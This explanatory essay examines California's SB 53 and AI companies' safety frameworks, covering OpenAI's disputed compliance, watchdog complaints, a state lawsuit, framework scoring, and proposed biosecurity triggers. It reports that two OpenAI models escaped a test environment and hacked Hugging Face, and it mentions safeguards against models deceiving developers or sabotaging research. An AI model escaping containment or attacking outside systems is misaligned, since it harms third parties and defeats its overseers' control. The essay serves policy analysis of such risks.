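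The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, said that this designation required safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their research. Its complaint said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called its framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require the safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model had not shown this autonomy in proxy tests, and that its internal experts agreed. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, thought the wording was unambiguous. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

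OpenAI treated doubt in opposite ways in the same document. It applied the protections for High cybersecurity capability without proof that the model had reached that level. It also lacked a robust test of long-range autonomy, but took that absence of evidence as a reason not to apply the additional safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use was not yet good enough to support a formal safeguards report. It was therefore more precautionary where its protections were ready than where they were unfinished, much as Anthropic was with CB-2. A court might accept OpenAI's reading of the framework, so this doesn't prove that the company broke the law. But SB 53's good-faith exception covers only statements, so sincerely misreading a framework might not excuse a failure to follow it.

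In July, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Several experts thought the models had reached Critical, a stronger designation than OpenAI had made, according to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*. OpenAI did not directly say whether it should have made the stronger designation, but said it was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, pointed out that OpenAI could dispute the designation because the definition of Critical covers unknown software flaws "of all severity levels". It was unclear whether the flaws in this attack were severe enough.

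The Midas Project's September complaint does involve biology. In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework for the new laws. It promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers in each of four categories, one of which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance, and called its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

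The complaint seems weaker for biology than for loss of control, another of the four categories. OpenAI published biological test results and a High designation, which give readers much of the information a tier would. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of loss of control. Still, OpenAI itself wrote the promise about tiers, and SB 53 requires a developer to summarise the results of assessments under its framework.

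California's lawsuit against OpenAI in November mainly concerns the Hugging Face attack. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. The complaint's first page cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

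SB 53 did not cover the hack, an omission that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, calls a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A developer has to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. There is a similar gap for biology, because misuse generally becomes reportable only after it has caused catastrophic harm. Anthropic's five misuse cases apparently would not have been reportable. In August, OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

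The closest biological example of missing protections is the filtering gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms. Whether the gap violated SB 53 would depend on whether Anthropic's framework promised filters on those platforms and whether the models were large enough for the law to apply.

### How precise the frameworks are

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the shortfall with known methods.

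The companies scored particularly badly on defining how much risk they would accept, with all twelve below 25%. Many thresholds used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Companies also tended to write that they "may consider" major steps such as a pause. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks are better suited to improving a company's internal practices than to holding it to account. They also thought it was legally unclear what would count as violating a framework under SB 53.

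The scores call for some caution. The criteria draw on industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. They also come from an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos, one of the scorers. Most importantly, a high score means that a company has written down a commitment, not that it keeps it. But the legal problem remains, because a court can enforce "apply filters if the model scores above 50%" far more easily than "apply appropriate safeguards if the risk is severe".

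### Public triggers and independent designation

Raj Panjabi, formerly the White House's top biosecurity official, wants officials to agree in advance on what evidence should prompt action. A clear trigger can prevent false alarms as well as missed emergencies. In 2023, after bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in Cambodia, Panjabi had to decide whether to alert the President. His team had already chosen sustained human-to-human transmission as the trigger. There was no sign of it in hospital data, so he advised waiting.

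Panjabi proposes three triggers for AI and biology, each with an action:

| Evidence to watch for | Proposed action |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve laboratory problems that used to need an expert | Independent testing of models before release |
| Someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern, or runs it through an automated laboratory | Watermarking and tracing for biological design tools |
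| AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | Wider screening by DNA suppliers and automated laboratories |

These triggers concern what people can do in a laboratory, so they are closer to the danger than a score on a virology quiz. The negative result of the 2025 laboratory trial would probably not have set off the third trigger. But the proposals are less precise than the bird flu rule, because they don't put a number on "substantially". They also treat independent testing as a response to the first kind of evidence, when it is equally a way to discover that evidence, so it would make little sense to wait for the trigger before starting the tests.

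A legislature could make the idea more precise by having a public body set the tests and passing scores, run the tests, and decide which models need stricter protections. The 65% model would then get the same treatment whichever company built it, and its developer would gain nothing from a vague framework. The law would still need a rule for inconclusive results. Officials who fear blame for an attack might designate almost every model, so the body should publish how often it designates models and review old decisions when better trials appear. It could publish the standard but keep the questions secret, to avoid spreading hazardous information and to stop developers from training their models to score just below the threshold.
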